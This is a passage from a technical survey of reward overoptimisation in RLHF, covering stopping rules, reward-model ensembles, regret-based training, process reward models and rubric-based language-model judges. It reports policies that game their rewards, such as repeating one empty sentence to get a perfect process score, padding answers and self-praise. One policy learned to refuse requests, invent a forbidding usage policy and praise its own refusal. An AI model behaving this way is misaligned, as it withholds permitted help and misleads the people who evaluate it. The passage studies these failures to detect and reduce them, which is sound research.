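Pessimism substantially improved results with the weakest reward model but made little difference with the strongest two. The comparison also favours the pessimistic sampler, because Huang and colleagues tuned b but kept n fixed at 8,192.

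They had also proved that best-of-n falls short of the best possible guarantee in general, even with a well-chosen n. Sriraman and Block (2026), in *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment*, dispute how much this matters. Doubling every proxy score changes the squared error but not which response best-of-n selects, so squared error is an odd way to judge a reward for this purpose. They instead measure how often the proxy and the true reward rank two of the base policy's responses differently, and they judge each method by its win rate against the base policy. On those measures, best-of-n with a well-chosen n is optimal up to a logarithmic factor, and the pessimistic sampler can be arbitrarily worse than a simpler rule.

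The two results are compatible because a win rate counts every defeat equally, whether the response is slightly worse than the base policy's or disastrous. Huang and colleagues' hard cases are rare responses with large losses, which barely affect a win rate. Monteiro Paes and colleagues give an example of what this can hide. A response that begins with a token refusal and then gives dangerous instructions may beat one that gives them directly, though both are unacceptable. Win rate is a reasonable measure of style and general helpfulness, but the average reward is better for a developer worried about rare serious failures.

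Too large an n still leads to reward hacking under the new measures. To remedy this, Sriraman and Block choose at random from the top 1/M of drafts by proxy score, keeping M fixed as n grows. In the invented case, M = 4 gives 92% full answers, 8% bluffs and a mean true reward of 0.836, however many drafts there are. With M = 16 the mean true reward is 0.644, so the choice of M still matters. Sriraman and Block expect ordinary best-of-n to remain the usual choice where n won't grow.

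None of these bounds gives a usable n. A typical reward model misorders about 20% of pairs. The hacking term in Sriraman and Block's bound is roughly n times the rate of disagreement, so at n = 5 it reaches 1 and the bound guarantees nothing. The bounds show which quantities matter, but the developer has to find the peak by measurement.

### Stopping rules

| Rule | Information it needs | How it can fail |
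| --- | --- | --- |
| Stop when the gold reward stops rising | Gold scores for fresh responses at each checkpoint | The judge shares the proxy's errors |
| Set n at the measured peak | Proxy and gold scores for one batch of drafts per prompt | Some prompts peak much earlier than the average |
| Fit the curve early and extrapolate | Gold scores and KL divergence at several early checkpoints | A small error in α/β moves the peak a long way |
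| Reuse a KL budget | A measured peak from the same algorithm and a similar reward model | The algorithm, data or reward model has changed |
| Limit how far any response can be favoured | Proxy scores, and gold scores to set the limit | The limit is too loose |

For reinforcement learning, the most direct rule is to score fresh responses with a trusted judge at each checkpoint and keep the best checkpoint. The developer shouldn't wait for a clear fall in the judge's scores, because in Wang and colleagues' 2026 runs the gold reward levelled off instead, and further training raised only the proxy reward. The highest of many noisy scores is partly due to luck, so the chosen checkpoint needs to be scored again on new prompts.

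Best-of-n is easier, because one batch of drafts gives the whole curve. Sort N drafts for a prompt from the lowest proxy score to the highest. The draft in position k would win among n randomly chosen drafts with probability

(number of ways to choose n − 1 drafts from the k − 1 below it) / (number of ways to choose n drafts from N)

With four drafts and n = 2, the probabilities are 0, 1/6, 2/6 and 3/6. Averaging the gold scores with these weights gives the expected gold reward for that n. Repeating the calculation for every n up to N shows where the expected gold reward peaks. Gao et al. and Aouad et al. both used this kind of estimator.

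The developer can use the same batch to forecast the effect of a KL penalty before any training, by averaging the gold scores with the weights exp(proxy/λ) for several values of λ. Monteiro Paes and colleagues found that their estimates of reward and KL divergence usually stabilised with about 1,000 drafts per prompt, but needed more when λ was small. No reweighting of 1,000 drafts can represent a divergence above log 1,000, or 6.9 nats. The forecast describes the exact optimum, so it is better for rejecting a bad reward model, or a λ that is clearly too small, than for choosing the step at which to stop PPO.

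A KL budget is the easiest rule to apply during a run, but the measured divergence is uncertain. Developers estimate it from the log ratios of sampled responses, and a few extreme ratios can dominate the average. *Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation* (2026) analyses the common fix of clipping those ratios. Clipping makes the estimate steadier but adds a bias that more samples don't remove. A budget measured with one clipping threshold therefore doesn't apply to a run that uses another.

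A developer with no judge better than the proxy can't locate the peak, because proxy reward and KL divergence can look the same on either side of it. The best option is to take the KL budget from the most similar run that somebody has measured and stop well short of it. If the curves have the shape that Gao and colleagues found, halving the budget loses less than a tenth of the gain.

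## Choosing and strengthening a scalar reward model

Stopping training early limits the damage from a reward model's errors, but it also gives up any improvement that a better reward model would have allowed. A developer can instead try to remove the errors or make them harder to exploit. Most proposals still give each response a single score, but change how the reward model learns that score or how training uses it.

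### Combining several reward models

Reward models trained on the same comparisons can be equally accurate on held-out pairs and still disagree about the unusual responses that a policy discovers. An ensemble scores each response with several of them. Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, compared three ways to combine the scores: take the average, take the lowest, or subtract a penalty for disagreement:

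score = average − w × variance

The invented reward model from earlier scores the full answer at 0.7, the thin answer at 0.5 and the bluff at 1.0. Suppose a second model scores the full answer at 0.8 and the thin one at 0.5. In one case it scores the bluff at 0.6, so the models disagree about it. In the other it scores the bluff at 0.9, so both models wrongly score it highest. The table shows the mean true reward after training with w = 2 and λ = 0.1.

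| Rule | Full answer | Bluff (models disagree) | True reward after training | Bluff (shared mistake) | True reward after training |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Average | 0.750 | 0.800 | 0.83 | 0.950 | 0.71 |
| Lowest score | 0.700 | 0.600 | 0.85 | 0.900 | 0.70 |
| Average − 2 × variance | 0.745 | 0.720 | 0.85 | 0.945 | 0.71 |

The first model alone would give 0.54. When the models disagree, averaging still ranks the bluff first but cuts the bluff's lead over the full answer from 0.3 to 0.05, which is enough to make training worthwhile. When the models share the mistake, every rule leaves the policy below its starting value of 0.737.

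Fitting to comparisons leaves a reward model's zero point arbitrary, so one model's scores may all be higher than another's. Taking the lowest score across models would then always pick the same model. In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) fixed this by adding a small penalty during fitting that pulls the sum of the two scores in each pair towards zero.

Monteiro Paes and colleagues treat each reward model in an ensemble as an independent draw from all the models that the training procedure might have produced, and call the average over all of those possible models r̄. They prove that the true reward of a policy trained on the average of n models approaches that of a policy trained on r̄, and that the gap shrinks in proportion to 1/√n. If the errors are unbiased, meaning that r̄ equals the true reward for every response, a large enough ensemble is as good as the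 true reward. If the models share an error, r̄ contains it, and a larger ensemble reproduces it more exactly.

We can't tell from the theorem how many models are enough. Its worst-case constant is exp(2R/λ)/λ, where R is the largest score, so for scores up to 1 and λ = 0.1 the constant is about 5 billion. Real ensembles may do far better than this worst case, but only experiments can show whether they do.

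### Evidence for and against ensembles

Coste and colleagues repeated Gao and colleagues' experiment with open models. The policy had 1.4 billion parameters, the gold reward model had 7 billion, and the proxies in the main runs had 44 million. In some runs they reversed 25% of the labels at random to imitate disagreement among raters. Each ensemble had five reward models trained on the same data with different random seeds.

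In best-of-n sampling with n up to 12,500, the ensembles' final gold reward was about 30% higher than a single model's with clean labels and about 75% higher with noisy ones. Taking the lowest score or subtracting the variance prevented overoptimisation, but averaging did not when the labels were noisy. Under PPO, the first two methods reduced overoptimisation, and adding a KL penalty with a weight of 0.01 prevented it. A single reward model needed a weight of 0.2, which substantially reduced the gold reward.

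The disagreement among the five models suggests why caution helped. With noisy labels, the variance of their scores grew about 2.5-fold during PPO when the policy maximised the average score, but only by about 20% when training penalised the variance. The policy trained on the average had evidently found responses that some of the models overrated. Using more than four or five models brought little further benefit.

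Eisenstein and colleagues asked whether five random seeds make an ensemble diverse enough. They pretrained the language model T5 from scratch five times at each of three sizes, then fine-tuned each copy into five reward models. For each task and size, the 25 reward models had almost the same accuracy, with a standard deviation of at most 1.2 percentage points. But given the same 16 drafts, two reward models from different pretraining runs scored different drafts highest more than half the time.

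Separate pretraining made better ensembles. On a summarisation task, best-of-n with five separately pretrained models beat the base policy 90% of the time, compared with 87.3% for five fine-tunings of one pretrained model and 85.3% for a single reward model. Under reinforcement learning, single models showed the most overoptimisation and separately pretrained ensembles the least. (These figures come from a larger reward model trained on the same comparisons. A language-model judge that had not seen the comparisons found more reward hacking, so an evaluator that shares the proxy's data may also share its errors.)

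Even in these ensembles, the reward models shared errors. When Eisenstein and colleagues trained a chatbot for helpfulness, about 50% of its answers were lists, compared with about 8% of the responses in the comparison data. Summaries doubled in length and copied more of the original post. When the reward was factual accuracy, summaries became shorter and left out numbers. Sometimes the reward models had all generalised in the same wrong way, rather than learning a preference in the labels. Lists, for example, were about as common among the rejected answers as among the preferred ones.

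Coste and colleagues measured success with a gold reward model, which can't reveal a habit that it also overvalues, while Eisenstein and colleagues looked for changes in the responses themselves. Coste and colleagues' artificial noise was also easy to counter, because labels reversed at random don't favour any particular style.

Mixing model families may not fix the problem either. In *Rent-Seeking Language Models*, the Qwen and Llama proxies both scored made-up details above honest uncertainty on the Llama base policy's responses, so combining them would probably not have corrected the error.

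### Averaging weights instead of scores

Running five reward models throughout training takes a lot of memory and computation. Weight-averaged reward models (WARM) avoid this by averaging the parameters of several fine-tuned models into one network. *The Energy Loss Phenomenon in RLHF* (2025), which compares methods for reducing reward hacking, averages six models, as originally recommended.

The models that WARM combines must start from the same pretrained network, because otherwise the same parameter can have a different role in each. WARM therefore can't use separately pretrained models, which made the most diverse ensembles. *Alignment Tampering* (2026) tested WARM with reward models that had learned to favour a bias. Under PPO, biased responses became common much faster with WARM than with two rival designs.

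### Penalising uncertainty

The variance of an ensemble's scores is one estimate of the reward's uncertainty, but a single model can provide an estimate with less compute. *Overcoming Reward Overoptimization via Adversarial Policy Optimization with Lightweight Uncertainty Estimation* (2024) proposes an estimate that a developer can add to any trained reward model. *Probabilistic Uncertain Reward Model* (2025) instead trains the reward model to output an estimate of its own uncertainty. It also describes a compromise between an ensemble and a single model, in which one network has several output heads and training uses the lowest of their scores.

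All these methods assume that the model's uncertainty is high for the responses it overrates. Eisenstein and colleagues point out that ensembles tend to capture uncertainty near the boundary between good and bad responses, but underestimate it far from the training data. If every member has learned to favour longer answers, they can all give a high score to an answer twice as long as any in the training data, and a penalty on their disagreement would barely lower that score. The penalty can also lower the score of a response that is unfamiliar because it is unusually good.

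### Preparing for the worst regret

Another approach considers a set of rewards, any of which might be the true one. Liu, Sun and Zheng's method, described earlier, trains the policy to do as well as possible under the least favourable reward in the set. Wang, Liu and Blanchet (2026), in *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, argue that this is too cautious and that the policy should instead minimise its worst-case regret. Regret is the reward the best policy would earn minus the reward the chosen policy earns, both measured by the same reward from the set.

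Regret counts only scoring errors that could have changed the choice of policy. If every answer to a prompt turns out to be worth one point less than its score, the policy's reward falls by a point, but its regret stays the same because every other policy would have lost that point too.

In Wang, Liu and Blanchet's version, an imaginary adversary may change the proxy's scores for a prompt by a total of at most δ. The Wasserstein distance in the title, which measures how far one distribution must shift to become another, sets this limit. An adversary who wants to lower the reward marks down the policy's most likely response, whatever its score, so the best defence is to spread probability evenly. An adversary who wants to raise the regret marks up a high-scoring response that the policy seldom writes, so the best defence is to favour the top-scoring response and keep some probability on those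 that score nearly as high.

The next table applies both rules to three responses with proxy scores of 1.0, 0.7 and 0.5, with δ = 1. If the proxy ranks them correctly, their true rewards are 0.9, 0.6 and 0.1. If the top-scoring response is the bluff, the true rewards are 0.1, 0.9 and 0.6.

| Training protects against | Probabilities of the three responses | True reward if the ranking is correct | True reward if the bluff is on top |
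| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Worst-case reward | 33%, 33%, 33% | 0.53 | 0.53 |
| Worst-case regret | 60%, 30%, 10% | 0.73 | 0.39 |

Wang, Liu and Blanchet prove that when the proxy's ranking is correct, minimising regret does at least as well as maximising the worst-case reward for the same δ. The last column shows the harm from this less cautious method when the proxy ranks the wrong response highest. The method also doesn't anchor the policy to the base policy, so the bluff's rarity under the base policy gives no protection against it.

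In practice, training adds a bonus for high-scoring responses that the policy rarely writes, and δ grows with the KL divergence. Wang, Liu and Blanchet trained a 500-million-parameter policy with each of several methods, using five random seeds and no KL penalty. The table gives each method's highest gain in gold reward.

| Method | Peak gain in gold reward |
| --- | --- |
| Worst-case regret | 1.43 |
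| GRPO on the ordinary proxy | 1.27 |
| PPO on the ordinary proxy | 1.20 |
| Ensemble with a variance penalty | 1.00 |
| Ensemble average | 0.94 |
| Worst-case reward | 0.79 |

The researchers tuned the regret method using scores from a stronger, trusted reward model. They set its initial δ by comparing these gold scores with proxy scores on a pilot sample, and chose its other settings using validation prompts that the stronger model scored. The worst-case-reward method used the same information about δ and still did worst, which supports the claim that it is too cautious. Both ensembles did worse than plain PPO, whereas Coste and colleagues had found that cautious ensembles did better than a single model even without a KL penalty, so the benefit of an ensemble under reinforcement learning evidently depends on the setting.

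### Removing known shortcuts

Sometimes a developer knows exactly what the reward model overvalues. *ODIN* (2024) addresses the case where that is length. As *The Energy Loss Phenomenon in RLHF* explains, the reward model gets two output heads that share an internal representation. Training steers the preference for length into one head and keeps the two heads orthogonal so that the other doesn't learn it too. The developer then discards the length head and trains the policy on the other head's reward.

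Preference comparisons alone don't show which features are shortcuts. If preferred answers tend to be better, longer and more likely to have headings, a network can fit the labels about equally well by rewarding quality alone or all three together. ODIN can set aside the part of the score that tracks length because a program can measure length. It doesn't do the same for headings, so any undue credit for them stays in the score, and the policy can exploit them once extra length no longer raises the score. Removing length can also remove deserved credit, because a longer answer sometimes contains more useful information.

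Other methods try to remove artefacts without needing a list of them. A robust reward model (RRM) learns from extra artificial pairs designed to separate preferences that depend on the prompt from artefacts that don't. In principle this can address length and headings together, but it seems less suited to sycophancy, because whether an answer agrees with the user depends on the prompt. InfoRM uses an information bottleneck to limit how much the reward model can retain about a response. This pushes the model to drop information that doesn't help predict the labels, but it can still keep a shortcut that does.

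The evidence for these two methods is mixed. In *Alignment Tampering*, both scored biased responses higher than unbiased ones, and PPO training with either method increased the bias. In Wang, Liu and Blanchet's comparison, InfoRM's gold reward peaked at 0.87, below plain PPO's 1.20.

Duan, Rong and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in RLHF via Bayesian Non-negative Reward Modeling*, change the form of the score itself:

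reward = θ₁φ₁ + θ₂φ₂ + … + θ_Kφ_K

Each θ is the strength of a learned factor in this response, and each φ is that factor's weight across all responses. Neither can be negative, so factors can add to the score but can't cancel each other, which makes each factor's contribution easier to inspect. The model learns a probability distribution for each value, so it also represents uncertainty. Training penalizes moving these distributions away from a starting assumption that most values are near zero. A factor that explains few labels tends to lose its weight, but a shortcut that explains many could keep it.

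The method raised a 2-billion-parameter reward model's accuracy on held-out pairs from 68.8% to 74.2%. Duan and colleagues also tested it on pairs in which the worse response was deliberately longer and better formatted. The correlation between length and score fell from 0.488 to 0.123, although nothing in its training labeled length as a shortcut.

The results of training a policy are less clear. Duan and colleagues used PPO on two models with 8 billion parameters and report average gains of 12.2 and 6.6 points over eight benchmarks, but the individual scores in the same table give average gains of only 7.5 and 0.2. Nearly all of the 7.5-point gain comes from two benchmarks. On one of them, a set of trivia questions, the score rose from 33% to 72%, which may reflect a change in how the model presents its answers more than new knowledge. In a blind comparison of 50 pairs, two human experts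 preferred the trained model 51% of the time and the original 31%. This shows that training helped, but training with an ordinary reward model might have helped as much.

### Letting the reward model read the policy's internal states

A fixed reward model becomes less reliable as the policy's responses move away from those the reward model was trained on. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (Huang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) proposes R2M, which updates the reward model at every training step without new human labels. Its reward model takes as input both the response and the policy's hidden states, the lists of numbers the policy computes internally as it processes the text. Huang, Xia and colleagues found that these states were more alike for two responses with the same preference label than for two with different labels, especially in the later layers.

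R2M adds an attention module that extracts information from the hidden states and mixes it into the reward model's own representation, giving it more weight as training proceeds. After each policy update, R2M takes the highest-scoring and lowest-scoring responses to each prompt, treats them as a preferred and a rejected answer, and refits the attention module and output head. The rest of the reward model stays frozen to limit computation. Another loss term spreads out the scores within each group of responses, because they tend to bunch together late in training.

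The table shows results with RLOO. The chat figures are win rates corrected for length for an 8-billion-parameter model. The summarisation figures are for a 2.8-billion-parameter model.

| Reward model | Chat win rate | Summarisation win rate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary and frozen | 28.4% | 75.3% |
| Reads hidden states, never refitted | 24.4% | 50.6% |
| Refitted without hidden states | 31.0% | 66.9% |
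| R2M | 34.5% | 81.6% |

Neither part was reliable alone. Replacing the hidden states with random noise lowered the chat win rate to 25.4%, so R2M uses information from them. On held-out pairs from the dataset that supplied the chat prompts, R2M's reward model was 69.2% accurate before the run and 78.6% after it. The ordinary reward model was 72.3% accurate on the same pairs.

A weakness of R2M is that it supplies its own labels. If a bluff gets the highest score in its group, the refit trains the reward model to prefer bluffs more strongly. The method can follow a changing policy, but it has no outside information to correct an error that was there from the start.

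### Scoring each step of the reasoning

A process reward model scores each step of a solution, which should make it easier to reward sound reasoning and find errors. But training requires one number for the whole solution, and the language model being trained can also exploit the rule that combines the step scores into that number.

*Reward Under Attack* (Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues, 2026) tested process reward models from two series. Skywork's models estimate the chance of eventual success after each step, so the solution's reward is the last step's score. Qwen's model is meant to identify the first mistake, so the reward is the lowest score of any step. Rephrasing a solution had suitably little effect in both series, changing the average reward by 0.02 or less. Inserting a false assumption lowered the average reward by 0.78 with Qwen's model but by only 0.15 with Skywork's.

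They then used GRPO to train a 1.5-billion-parameter policy on problems from AIME 2024, a difficult mathematics competition, with the process reward as the only signal.

| Process reward model | Reward reached | Correct answers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Skywork, 1.5 billion parameters | above 0.8, from about 0.1 | 3–4% at best |
| Qwen, 7 billion parameters | 1.0 within 100 steps | 0% |

With Qwen's model, the policy ended up giving the same reply to every problem: "Alright, let's solve this problem step by step." The sentence contains no mistake, so its lowest step score is perfect. With Skywork's model, the policy wrote elaborate but faulty solutions. To see how much of the reward came from style, Tiwari and colleagues rephrased the trained policy's solutions to problems from the following year. The average reward fell from 0.641 to 0.472. The untrained policy's average was 0.246, so 43%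 of the gain depended on wording. The other 57% remained after rephrasing, but it can't have come from correct solutions because accuracy was near zero.

A policy this small almost never solves an AIME problem, so training had few correct solutions to reinforce, and the result may exaggerate what would happen with a stronger policy. It still shows that the reward could rise to its maximum with no correct answers.

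Tiwari and colleagues also searched directly for strings that raise the reward of flawed solutions. On held-out problems, a 100-token string raised the small Skywork model's average score from 0.305 to 0.924. The same attack lowered the Qwen model's score from 0.287 to 0.245, but ordinary reinforcement learning defeated that model completely. Resistance to one kind of attack is therefore poor evidence of resistance to training. Where a program can check the final answer, combining that check with the step scores would remove the incentive to write solutions that never reach an answer.

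### Comparing the designs

| Design | What it assumes | Extra cost | Tested with |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ensemble | The members make different mistakes | Training and running about five models | Reinforcement learning and best-of-n |
| Weight averaging | The mistakes differ although the models share a starting network | Training several models, running one | Reinforcement learning and best-of-n |
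| Uncertainty from one model | The model is unsure about what it overrates | Small | Reinforcement learning |
| Worst-case regret | The proxy is mostly right about the best responses | Little computation, but gold scores to set δ | Reinforcement learning |
| Separate length head | A program can measure the shortcut | One extra output head | Reinforcement learning |
| RRM | The shortcut doesn't depend on the prompt | Extra training pairs | Reinforcement learning and best-of-n |
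| InfoRM | The shortcut contributes little to predicting the labels | An extra training term | Reinforcement learning and best-of-n |
| Bayesian non-negative model | Shortcuts explain few of the labels | A new output layer and one more setting to tune | Reinforcement learning and best-of-n |
| R2M | The reward model already ranks the best and worst responses correctly | A small refit at every step | Reinforcement learning |
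| Process reward model | Steps that look correct add up to a solution | Judgments of individual steps | Reinforcement learning |

To choose among these remedies, a developer can collect responses that a trusted judge says the current reward model overrates, then score them with several other reward models. If the scores differ widely, an ensemble or an uncertainty penalty should help. If every model overrates the same responses, adding more models won't help, and the developer needs information that the original comparisons lacked: a way to measure the shortcut, fresh labels on those responses, or a check on the final answer.

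## Using language-model judges and written rubrics as the reward

A generative reward model is a language model that usually writes an assessment before it gives a score or picks the better of two responses. A developer can use its instructions to supply information that the comparisons lacked. The instructions may ask for an overall judgment or contain a rubric, a list of criteria for the model to check one by one.

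### From criteria to a score

Suppose a user who takes warfarin, a drug that prevents blood clots, asks whether ibuprofen is safe for a headache. A short, honest answer says no, because the combination makes bleeding more likely, and suggests paracetamol at the normal dose. A long, padded answer surveys the common painkillers, lists warning signs and recommends talking to a pharmacist, but never tells the user to avoid ibuprofen. This invented rubric has five criteria, and the last describes something an answer should not do.

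| Criterion | Weight | Honest answer | Padded answer |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Advises against ibuprofen | 3 | yes | no |
| Names a safer painkiller | 2 | yes | yes |
| Lists signs of bleeding | 2 | no | yes |
| Suggests asking a doctor or pharmacist | 2 | no | yes |
| Recommends more than the safe dose | −2 | no | no |
| Score | | 0.64 | 0.73 |

The scores follow a formula from *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026). A response earns the weight of each desirable criterion it meets and each undesirable one it avoids. The judge's program then divides the sum by the total weight of all the criteria, treating negative weights as positive. The honest answer gets 7/11 and the padded one 8/11.

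The padded answer scores higher even though it fails the most important criterion. If the judge mistakenly counted a general discussion of bleeding as advice against ibuprofen, the padded answer would get full marks and the gap would widen. Adding the false claim that taking the two drugs a few hours apart removes the risk would not lower its score, because no criterion covers that claim.

An advantage of rubrics is that a developer can see all of these faults and correct them by reweighting, rewording or adding criteria. The judge can also check claims against a reference answer, and it can be a much stronger model than the one being trained. Training on rubrics has produced good results in some areas. In *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026), training on writing rubrics raised a 4-billion-parameter model's score on a writing benchmark from 49 to 65, and two judges that were not given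 a rubric preferred the untrained model's writing in at most 1.4% of pairs.

The case against language-model judges and written rubrics is that the judge is still a learned proxy with its own biases, and no rubric covers everything that can go wrong with an answer.

### Judges that reason before they answer

Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, tested how a judge's design and size affect story-writing policies trained on its rewards. They fitted a 32-billion-parameter judge to 21,000 pairs of stories from Reddit, treating the story with more votes as better. This judge agreed with the votes on 79% of held-out pairs. They used it to supply the gold reward and to label about 22,000 pairs for training smaller judges of 0.6 to 14 billion parameters.

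Half of the smaller judges gave only a verdict and were trained to imitate the gold labels. The others reasoned first and were trained by reinforcement learning, with a reward for each correct verdict. Raychev and colleagues then trained policies of 0.6 to 8 billion parameters with an online form of DPO, in which the policy keeps writing new pairs of stories and learns from the judge's choice between them. They used the gold judge's comparisons to calculate an Elo rating for each policy.

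The reasoning judges were more accurate on fixed pairs at every size. But the answer-only judges produced policies with higher peak ratings in seven of eight matched settings. Their average lead over all eight was 126 points, which on the usual Elo scale means winning about two comparisons in three. Accuracy on fixed pairs was also a poor guide within a single training run. One reasoning judge's accuracy rose from 79.2% to 82.3% between steps 250 and 300 of its training, yet the earlier version trained the better policy.

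Larger judges generally produced better policies, even when the judge was larger than the policy. With a 4-billion-parameter policy, answer-only judges of 4, 8 and 14 billion parameters led to peak ratings of 1,488, 1,549 and 1,719. Among reasoning judges, however, the 8-billion-parameter judge did slightly better than the 14-billion one.

Raychev and colleagues qualify these claims. The two kinds of judge differed in training method as well as format, so reasoning itself may not be the problem. The gold judge was an answer-only model from the same family as the others, and may have similar preferences to the answer-only judges. A different model compared 80 pairs of stories and chose the answer-only policy's story in 42, which is inconclusive. High ratings also didn't guarantee variety. In one setting, 94% of the stories from the best answer-only policy opened with the same line. The main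 experiments covered only creative writing and one model family.

Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, got the opposite ranking on general chat prompts. Their gold judge was the open model gpt-oss-120b, and the smaller judges scored each response from 0 to 9. Policies trained with judges that didn't reason came to earn nearly perfect scores from those judges while the gold score fell. Larger judges delayed the fall but didn't prevent it. When the judges reasoned before scoring, the gold score kept rising.

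The researchers then read the policies' responses. A policy based on Llama 3.1 8B had learned to refuse the request, invent a usage policy that forbade it, and add a note saying that the refusal was correct. It followed this pattern consistently in the 100 or so responses they inspected. The gold judge still rated these responses highly after the researchers rewrote its instructions to describe the trick. The same policy won about 90% of comparisons on a creative-writing benchmark judged by GPT-4.1, ahead of Gemini 2.5. A rising gold reward can therefore mean that the policy has learned to exploit the gold judge as well.

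The two studies may be compatible. The reasoning judges that kept the gold score rising had first learned to imitate the gold judge's written reasoning. When Liu, Yu and colleagues trained judges with reinforcement learning alone, as Raychev and colleagues had, the policies exploited them just as they exploited judges that didn't reason. Imitation may have passed on the gold judge's weaknesses along with its standards, which would explain why a policy trained against the copy could also exploit the original. Lai and colleagues' finding that a judge's reasons predict training results better than its verdicts do also suggests that the content of the reasoning matters.

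Policies learned to exploit judges that gave a score without reasoning, even when those judges had rubrics. The gold judge wrote a rubric for every prompt, which raised one such judge's agreement with the gold judge from 0.88 to 0.90.

A language-model judge can provide a useful reward without writing an assessment. *Small Language Models as Judges for Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compares an 8-billion-parameter generative judge with a 1.7-billion-parameter probe that gives only verdicts. The policy trained with the probe scored 0.643 on science questions, compared with 0.594 for the one trained with the generative judge, and the probe took about a tenth of the time to judge answers. But GPT-4o supplied both the probe's training labels and the final scores, which may have favoured the probe.

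### Telling a weak judge from an incomplete rubric

A rubric score can rise without a real improvement if the judge credits criteria that the response doesn't meet, or if the response meets the criteria but is worse in ways they don't mention. Mahmoud and colleagues separated these two faults. They trained 7-billion-parameter policies on medical and science questions, using GPT-4o-mini as a weak judge and GPT-OSS-120B as a strong one. A panel of three leading models from different companies then graded the same responses against the same rubrics, so any disagreement came from the training judge.

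At each checkpoint, the researchers counted the criteria that the training judge had just begun to credit but all three panel members rejected.

| Training judge | Subject | Agreement with the panel before training | New credits that the whole panel rejected |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Weak | Medicine | 83% | 39%, rising to 65% |
| Weak | Science | 76% | 63%, rising to 75% |
| Strong | Medicine | 92% | 15–21% throughout |
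| Strong | Science | 92% | 19–28% throughout |

By the end of training, most of the new credit the weak judge gave the policy was mistaken. The same problem appeared on HealthBench, a public test of medical conversations with criteria written by physicians. The policy trained with the weak judge peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450, while the one trained with the strong judge kept improving.

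Mahmoud and colleagues sorted by cause 53,447 cases in which a judge wrongly credited a response with meeting a criterion. In 36%, the response met only part of a multi-part criterion. In 35%, the judge credited something the response did not state, and in 29% it accepted a related idea or a general topic match in place of the specific claim. Counting a discussion of bleeding as advice against ibuprofen would be a mistake of this last kind. The weak judge made about seven times as many mistakes as the strong one, but the mix of causes was nearly the same.

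To test the rubrics themselves, the panel compared responses from before and after training, both with the rubric and without it. For the medical policy trained with the strong judge, the panel preferred the trained model on 85.8% of prompts when it used the rubric, but preferred the untrained model on 78.4% when it didn't. On a seven-point scale, the trained model's answers scored 1.1 points higher than the untrained model's for completeness, but 0.9 lower for factual correctness, 1.1 lower for relevance and 2.9 lower for conciseness.

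A possible reason is that about 90% of the rubrics' weight went to the presence of something, such as a fact or a disclaimer, and only 9% to verified correctness or the absence of a fault. Listing every way an answer can mislead is much harder than listing what a good answer should mention. Mahmoud and colleagues acknowledge that this evidence is correlational, since they didn't retrain with different weights.

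They also found a warning sign that requires no panel. They sampled responses with the rubric in the policy's prompt, then measured how much less likely the policy was to write those responses without the rubric. This gap shrinks as the policy learns to follow the rubric without seeing it. In every run, the gap was smallest within 100 steps of the panel score's peak, even when the training judge's score was still rising.

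Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, isolated the judge's faults by adding one on purpose:

reward = rubric score + 0.5 × bonus

The bonus was 1 if the response contained a chosen feature and 0 otherwise. The features were particular words, blessings, self-praise and a fixed layout. Because the researchers knew what the fault was, they could track the original rubric score separately. This design can't reveal criteria missing from the rubric, since the original score uses the same rubric.

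A 4-billion-parameter policy learned to exploit the bonus in six of eight settings. It began exploiting favoured words and blessings between steps 68 and 116, but began exploiting self-praise only after about 460 steps. This difference matched how each feature related to quality early in training, when the odds of self-praise were only about half as high in good responses as in poor ones. The rubric score therefore discouraged self-praise at first, as the covariance rule described earlier would predict.

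On HealthBench, training without a bonus raised the policy's score from 42.8 to 47.4, while training with the self-praise bonus lowered it to 36.1. A general chat benchmark was less reliable for detecting the damage. After training on instruction-following prompts, the self-praising policy scored 10.5 on that benchmark and the policy trained without a bonus scored 8.5, possibly because the benchmark's judge also gave higher scores to self-praise.

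### How the criteria are combined

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* attributes the problem mainly to the weighted sum rather than to missing criteria. Adding up points lets a policy make up for a missing decision with advice nobody asked for, as the padded answer does. The experiments used medical rubrics and measured coverage and appropriateness on HealthBench. Coverage is the score on the kind of criteria that training rewards, and appropriateness is the score on physicians' criteria kept out of training. Training a 4-billion-parameter model raised coverage from 26.6 to 32.1 and lowered appropriateness from 54.1 to 26.0.

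The incentive was visible before any training. Adding the name of a concrete item to an answer, with no analysis, raised its reward by 7.3 points, while deleting the key recommendation lowered it by only 0.9.

The proposed fix, ProRubric, puts related criteria into groups, and a response earns a group's weight only if it meets every criterion in the group. In the warfarin example, one group could contain the three criteria about what to take, with a total weight of 7, and another could contain the two about what to watch for and whom to ask, with a total weight of 4. The honest answer would then score 7/11, or 0.64, and the padded one 4/11, or 0.36.

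Grouping the original criteria without rewording them recovered about a third of the lost appropriateness. Shortening the answers by 42% recovered almost none, so length alone did not cause the loss. The full method also gives each group a condition that voids it, such as delaying urgent care. It raised coverage to 35.0 and appropriateness to 36.8, still far below the untrained model's 54.1. The sum therefore explains part of the loss. The voiding conditions are in effect new criteria for faults the rubric had missed, so the improvement also fits Mahmoud and colleagues' explanation.

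Judges without a rubric are also an imperfect check. When two of them compared models before and after training on science questions, one preferred the untrained model in 1% of pairs and the other in 90%.

Trade-offs also occur within a rubric. *Intra-Rubric Reward Divergence* (Xia, Xu and Shi, 2026) found that some parts of the score fell systematically as the total rose. Xia, Xu and Shi reduced the problem by comparing responses on each part separately. They also inferred missing parts of the rubric from overall preferences.

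### Repairing rubrics

A fixed rubric rewards the same habit at every training step. In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) hide a random share of each rubric's criteria at each step, and find that hiding 30% to 50% of them works best. They score all responses to a prompt on the same remaining criteria, so the scores stay comparable.

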